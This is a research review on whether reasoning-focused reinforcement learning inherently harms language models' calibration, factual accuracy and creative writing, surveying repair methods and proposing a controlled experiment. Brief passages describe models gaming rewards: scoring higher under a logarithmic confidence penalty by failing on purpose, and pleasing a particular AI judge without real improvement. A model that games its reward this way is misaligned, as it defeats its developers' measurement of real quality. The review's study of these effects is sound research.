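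A graph can show a model's reasoning score on the horizontal axis and its score on another skill, such as story writing, on the vertical axis. For each reasoning score, there is a best writing score that a model of a given size could reach by any method. These best scores form the trade-off limit, which nobody can draw because nobody can try every method.

Suppose reasoning training raises a model's reasoning score from 50 to 80 and lowers its writing score from 70 to 60. The limit is the highest writing score possible at a reasoning score of 80. If the limit is 60, the whole loss is inherent. If it is 70 or more, the whole loss is transitional. If it is 66, better methods could recover six of the ten lost points.

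A single model that scored 80 and 70 would refute the strict claim for that skill, model size and level of reasoning. Scores of 65 and 70 would not be enough, because the unavoidable loss might begin only above 65.

A regression that the methods tried so far cannot repair may still be repairable. Phan and colleagues found that their image model got worse at outlining parts of pictures when they trained it only on reasoning, and they tested several remedies. Most involved replay, which mixes other tasks back into the training. Their own method, RECAP, also adjusts the weight of each goal throughout training, giving more to goals that are still improving or fluctuating and less to those that have levelled off, such as putting the answer in the right format.

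| Training | LISA (outlining) | MathVerse | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.1 | 26.3 | 9.5 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 40.7 | 24.9 |
| Replay, with a penalty for drifting from the start | 65.1 | 34.0 | 18.4 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 36.1 | 22.1 |
| Replay, adjusted weights (RECAP) | 67.2 | 40.8 | 25.1 |

RECAP, in the last row of the table, fully preserved both the outlining skill and the mathematics. Every other remedy that preserved the outlining skill lost some of the mathematics, so without RECAP the table would look like good evidence of a trade-off. RECAP's replayed data included a task close to the LISA test, so the model may have relearned the skill as well as retained it. Even then, the strict claim of a trade-off fails, because it covers every method, including practice. But a program could check the answers to the practice tasks, which it can't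 do for stories.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The best-documented repair concerns calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q* after each answer and added a Brier-score penalty to the usual reward:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

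*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward by reporting its confidence honestly. For example, if an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.64 when the model says 80% and 0.60 when it says 100%. With honest confidence, the average reward is *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy for calibration.

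A logarithmic penalty for bad confidence lacks this property. An honest answer with an even chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. The model would therefore score higher by failing on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on either mathematics or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They also tested the models on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data.

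| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
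| Maths, with confidence term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Ordinary RLVR lowered the calibration error on the trained tasks, because accuracy rose toward the model's high confidence. On the other tests, it raised the error by 0.06 and 0.04. Adding the confidence term removed this regression and brought the error down to roughly half the base model's, while lowering accuracy on the trained tasks by less than one point.

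The reward, rather than the prompt, accounts for most of this. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty too, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence term had an error of only 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. A repair can also cause new damage. In one variant, they trained a copy to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 before the maths training. It had the lowest calibration error on the other tests, 0.18, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, four points below the base model's.

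Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tried the same reward on Qwen3-8B and found a larger loss of accuracy. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 40.0% with ordinary RLVR and 32.8% with the confidence term. That test has only 30 problems, and the averages over five maths tests were much closer, at 57.4% and 56.5%, when both models had to state their confidence. On three coding tests, though, the average fell from 51.4% to 48.2%.

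They explain that the two goals conflict when a model is overconfident, because updates that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence that should fall. They therefore separated the goals, so that the reward for a right answer changes only how the model writes its reasoning and answer, and the reward for honest confidence changes only how it writes the confidence figure. With this method, average accuracy was 60.8% in mathematics and 51.5% in code, level with the best results from ordinary RLVR. The calibration error in mathematics was 0.128, compared with 0.372 for ordinary RLVR with stated confidence.

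The conflict that Ma and colleagues call "fundamental" concerns the direction of the next step in training. Their own repair shows that it doesn't limit where the model can end up, so the strict claim is wrong for stated confidence in models of this size. The repairs are still incomplete, since the error on unfamiliar questions is high, at 0.21 to 0.25.

### Checking each step for facts

Li and Ng, who attribute hallucination to rewards based only on the final answer, tested a reward that also covers the reasoning. A checking model compares each sentence with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the usual 1 or 0 for the answer plus the average sentence score. Training also discourages contradicted sentences within a good response and encourages supported ones within a bad response. Li and Ng used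 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions. In the table, higher is better on every test.

| Model | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.7 | 38.2 | 48.0 | 39.5 |
| The same, with fact-checked steps | 75.5 | 58.4 | 83.0 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.8 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 96.4 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

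The repaired model improved on everything, and Li and Ng report that ordinary RLVR on the same mixture did worse in both mathematics and HaluEval. But it is still 17 points behind the distilled model in mathematics. On the trade-off graph it lies well to the left, so it can't show that a small model could reach 93 and stay truthful. (The distilled model's HaluEval score is well below chance, so format problems probably lowered it too.)

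The paper gives less attention to its comparison of GPT-4o and o1, but this comparison bears more directly on the limit. OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and somewhat better on all three hallucination tests. This shows that a model can have both a very high maths score and a comparatively good truthfulness score. The effect of reasoning training remains unclear, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

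### Blending old and new models

Another repair takes much less compute because it needs no training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended the weights of base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. On GPQA, a science test, a blend of 70% instruction-tuned and 30% base Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0%, above both the base model (31.5%) and the instruction-tuned one (29.1%). The blend's calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the instruction-tuned model. Blends of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gave answers that were both varied and useful.

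However, the blends followed instructions less well as the base model's share grew, and they produced more toxic text. A graph with two axes can't show a loss in a third skill, so testing a claimed repair requires measuring skills beyond the two it was meant to reconcile.

Blending may also work less well for reasoning models. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) blended models that answer directly with models that think first. At 30 billion parameters, most of the gain on AIME 2024 appeared as the thinking model's share of the blend rose from 60% to 63%. A developer who wanted to keep that gain could give the other model at most about 37% of the blend.

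### Repairs for creative work

In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) chose Codenames as a creative task that a program could score. In this game, one player gives a one-word clue to lead teammates to certain words on a board and away from the others. The clue "platform" could link *chair*, *altar* and *stage*. The reward is the share of target words guessed, minus the share of other words guessed, minus the share of guesses that aren't on the board. If the guesser finds three of four targets and also picks one of five other words, the reward is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55.

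They trained three Qwen3 models this way for 230 steps. The table shows scores before and after.

| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 43.3 → 56.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 | 80.0 → 66.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science (%) | 41.4 → 47.0 | 52.5 → 54.5 | 61.1 → 59.1 |
| Short stories, creativity | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
| Longer stories, out of 100 | 31.4 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 39.6 | 48.2 → 48.8 |
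| Variety of words in lists | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.11 | 0.26 → 0.28 |

The largest model improved on 20 of 23 creativity measures, while most of its reasoning scores fell. The smaller models gained in reasoning but lost variety. Deshpande and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off whose direction depends on model size, but three models are too few to establish that. The drop from 80.0% to 66.7% is a difference of four problems out of 30, and the same model's score on AIME 2025 didn't change.

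The models had reasoning training before the experiment, and nobody measured how creative they were before that training. The results therefore suggest that RLVR needn't harm creative work if the training task calls for creativity, but they don't show that a model can regain creativity it lost through earlier RLVR. Deshpande and colleagues also didn't train a copy on a different game, so any further RLVR might have had similar effects.

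Prompting can recover variety without risking the model's reasoning, because it leaves the model unchanged. The best-known method is verbalized sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for many answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities and a version with probabilities covered 87.2%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

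Where such a prompt works, only the default had changed, but it doesn't always work, as Springer and colleagues found with stories. Style is even harder to change by prompting. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* describes a common experience in which a model is told to drop its usual style but gradually returns to it.

Other methods change the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some layers of post-trained models to their pretrained values. This made answers to open-ended questions more varied in three model families while keeping most answers correct, and the benefit remained when the prompt also used verbalized sampling. *PRISM* (2026) reports a way to keep a model's solutions varied during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which is closer to the training that people blame for regressions. Neither result concerns the quality of prose.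 *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) argues that most evaluations measure variety and quality separately. A repair that raised one and lowered the other would pass the tests that measure only the one it raised.

### Repairs that only the judge can see

Most evidence that a creative repair worked comes from an AI judge. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the stories in the Codenames experiment, and Claude Opus had also helped write the topics and word lists for the training boards. The models may have learned associations that this judge in particular scores highly.

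The 8-billion-parameter model's short-story score rose by 0.19. The reported decimals are consistent with an average over 70 stories, which would make the total gain 13 points. If the standard deviation across stories is 0.7 points, the gain is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. Several of the 20 improved measures come from the same stories, so they are not 20 independent pieces of evidence.

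The danger is greater when the judge also supplies the reward, because the model's point on the graph can rise even if readers see no improvement. Letting the model reward itself doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Native Reasoning Models* that this often makes outputs converge on simple, repetitive ones.

In mathematics, researchers can catch the problem with an answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small model with a reward that did not use the correct answers, then graded it against an answer key not used in training. Its score on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly what training on the answer key achieved. On problems that the model mostly failed, however, the reward estimated a 28% chance of success when the true rate was 17%. Stories have no answer key, so only blinded readers could expose such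 an error.

### What indirect evidence can add

Repairs are still few, so patterns across many models also have to carry some weight. They mostly separate the three readings of "inherent" poorly.

If a loss grows with the amount of RLVR, the training probably causes it. That counts against simple neglect, but both the strict reading and the reward reading predict such growth. During Ma and colleagues' ordinary RLVR run, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its overconfidence score rose from 0.312 to 0.362, while its ordinary calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248. (By their formula, the overconfidence score is part of the calibration error and can't exceed it, so they must have averaged it differently.) Longer training hurt Phan and colleagues' reasoning-only model but not the RECAP version, so the other tasks in the training evidently mattered more than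 its length.

The strict reading predicts that the same loss will appear at many developers. Hu and colleagues found worse calibration in all seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models they compared on one knowledge test. In the largest model, calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48 while accuracy barely changed. But developers also copy each other's methods, train on each other's outputs, compete on the same leaderboards and sell to the same programmers. Any of these could spread an avoidable fault, so finding one model without the loss is more informative than finding another with it.

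Recovery in a later release favours the transitional view, as when OpenAI's small reasoning models went from 75% wrong answers on SimpleQA to 26% in one generation. It counts against the strict claim only if reasoning did not get worse and the recovery did not come from a larger model size. A larger model could be better at both skills even if, at any given size, more reasoning still reduced the other skill. Outsiders usually can't check whether size explains a recovery, because companies rarely disclose the size of their models.

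Repair might also involve smaller trade-offs in larger models, which would suggest that frontier models can avoid the loss. Hu and colleagues found that blending raised accuracy by more than four points over the instruction-tuned model at 12 and 27 billion parameters, but by very little in smaller models. Part of this difference arose because instruction tuning had lowered the accuracy of the two larger models, by 2.6 and 1.6 points, and raised that of the smaller ones, so blending had more damage to undo in those two. In the Codenames experiment, however, only the largest model appeared to lose reasoning ability as its creativity improved.

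### When no reward tracks quality

The rewards that repaired calibration and factual accuracy all relied on something a program could check. The strongest case for an inherent loss starts with skills that have no such check. If no reward can measure the quality of prose, then training optimizes heavily for mathematics with nothing to keep the prose from getting worse.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) give this worry some support in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They wanted to train reasoning on long answers that no program could mark, including written proofs and replies to general instructions. Rewarding an exact match with a reference answer was hopeless, because even a model that gave each word of a 200-word reference a 90% chance would reproduce the whole text less than once in a billion attempts. They had more success rewarding the log probability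 that the model assigned to the reference answer after reasoning. But this did only about as well as ordinary imitation of the answers, and the models reached that level by cutting their reasoning to almost nothing. Attempts to keep the reasoning long made the results worse.

Wang and colleagues report better results with a related reward, which gives extra weight to the words of the reference answer that are hardest for the model to predict. Their method clearly outperformed imitation, with the largest gains on complex reasoning. It doesn't help much with stories, because a good story that was nothing like the reference would still get a low reward.

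The reward problem explains why writing might fail to improve, but not why it has to get worse. Keeping a skill requires less than improving it. A developer can replay good human prose during reasoning training, blend in some of the old model, or limit how far the model drifts from it. None of these methods needs a program that recognises a good story. Developers can also pay skilled readers to compare outputs, but this is slow and expensive, so whether they do it depends on their priorities.

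To show that the loss is unavoidable, and not just the result of a missing reward, a defender of the strict claim has to show that better reasoning uses up something that good writing needs. Variety is the obvious candidate, but the pass-or-fail reward in RLVR doesn't require a model to lose it. The expected reward is the total probability of all the correct solutions, so a model that always writes the same correct proof gets 1, and so does a model that spreads its attempts evenly over ten correct proofs. Ma and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they claim to prove that, without a term to encourage variety, the best possible response to such a reward is to put all probability on a single correct solution. RLVR may well still narrow a model in practice.

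The argument from missing rewards is therefore strongest as a prediction about what happens by default, and nobody has yet properly tested it on prose.

### A decisive experiment

A proper test would start several training runs from one checkpoint and change only the training mix. Agnihotri and Kapoor's design is a good model, although they work for the company that built the reward they tested. They kept every other setting the same, wrote down six hypotheses before reinforcement learning began, and included a run with random rewards. That run gained only 0.65 points, which could be chance, so more training alone does not explain the 4.65-point gain from their own reward.

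For writing, the experiment should start from an open checkpoint that can follow instructions but hasn't had reasoning training. Three training mixes would separate the three readings. The table shows the predicted story quality, relative to the starting checkpoint, among models that reach the same reasoning score.

| Training mix | Strict reading | Reward reading | Priorities reading |
|---|---|---|---|
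| Maths and code, pass-or-fail reward | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Maths and code, a different reward | Worse | No worse | Worse |
| Maths and code, pass-or-fail reward, plus writing practice | Worse | Worse | No worse |

A fourth run with random rewards would show whether further training harms prose regardless of what the model learns from it. Each mix needs at least three runs, because a single good result can be due to chance.

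Every run should use the same amount of computing power. The mix with writing practice would then spend less of it on mathematics and might finish with a lower reasoning score, a loss that a developer would also face in practice. To test the strict claim, the researchers would also save checkpoints during training and compare models with the same reasoning score, training the slower mixes for longer if necessary. Agnihotri and Kapoor put the uncertainty of each checkpoint's MATH500 score at about 1.8 points either way. Using four times as many problems would roughly halve that uncertainty.

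The researchers should write the story prompts before training, keep them private and never change them. Each model would write several stories per prompt so that readers could spot any repetition. Expert readers would compare the trained model's stories with those from the starting checkpoint, without knowing which was which. An AI judge could score the same stories, but only to find out how far it agreed with the readers.

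"No worse" needs a definition, because failing to find a decline doesn't rule one out. Suppose the researchers decide in advance that a trained model passes if they can exclude a preference of 55 to 45 or more for the starting checkpoint. If the two models are equally good, the researchers need about 620 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of the trained model passing, using a one-sided 5% test. That requires a different prompt for each comparison, or more readings in total if several readers share a prompt.

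They should publish all of this beforehand, along with each side's predictions and the reasoning gain that would count as large enough. Otherwise, a defender of the strict claim could always answer a successful repair by saying that the real loss starts at a higher level of reasoning. That reply would still be legitimate for frontier models, so the experiment should cover at least two model sizes, and a frontier developer would have to repeat it. The intermediate checkpoints it needs probably exist already, since companies are likely to keep them to restart interrupted training.
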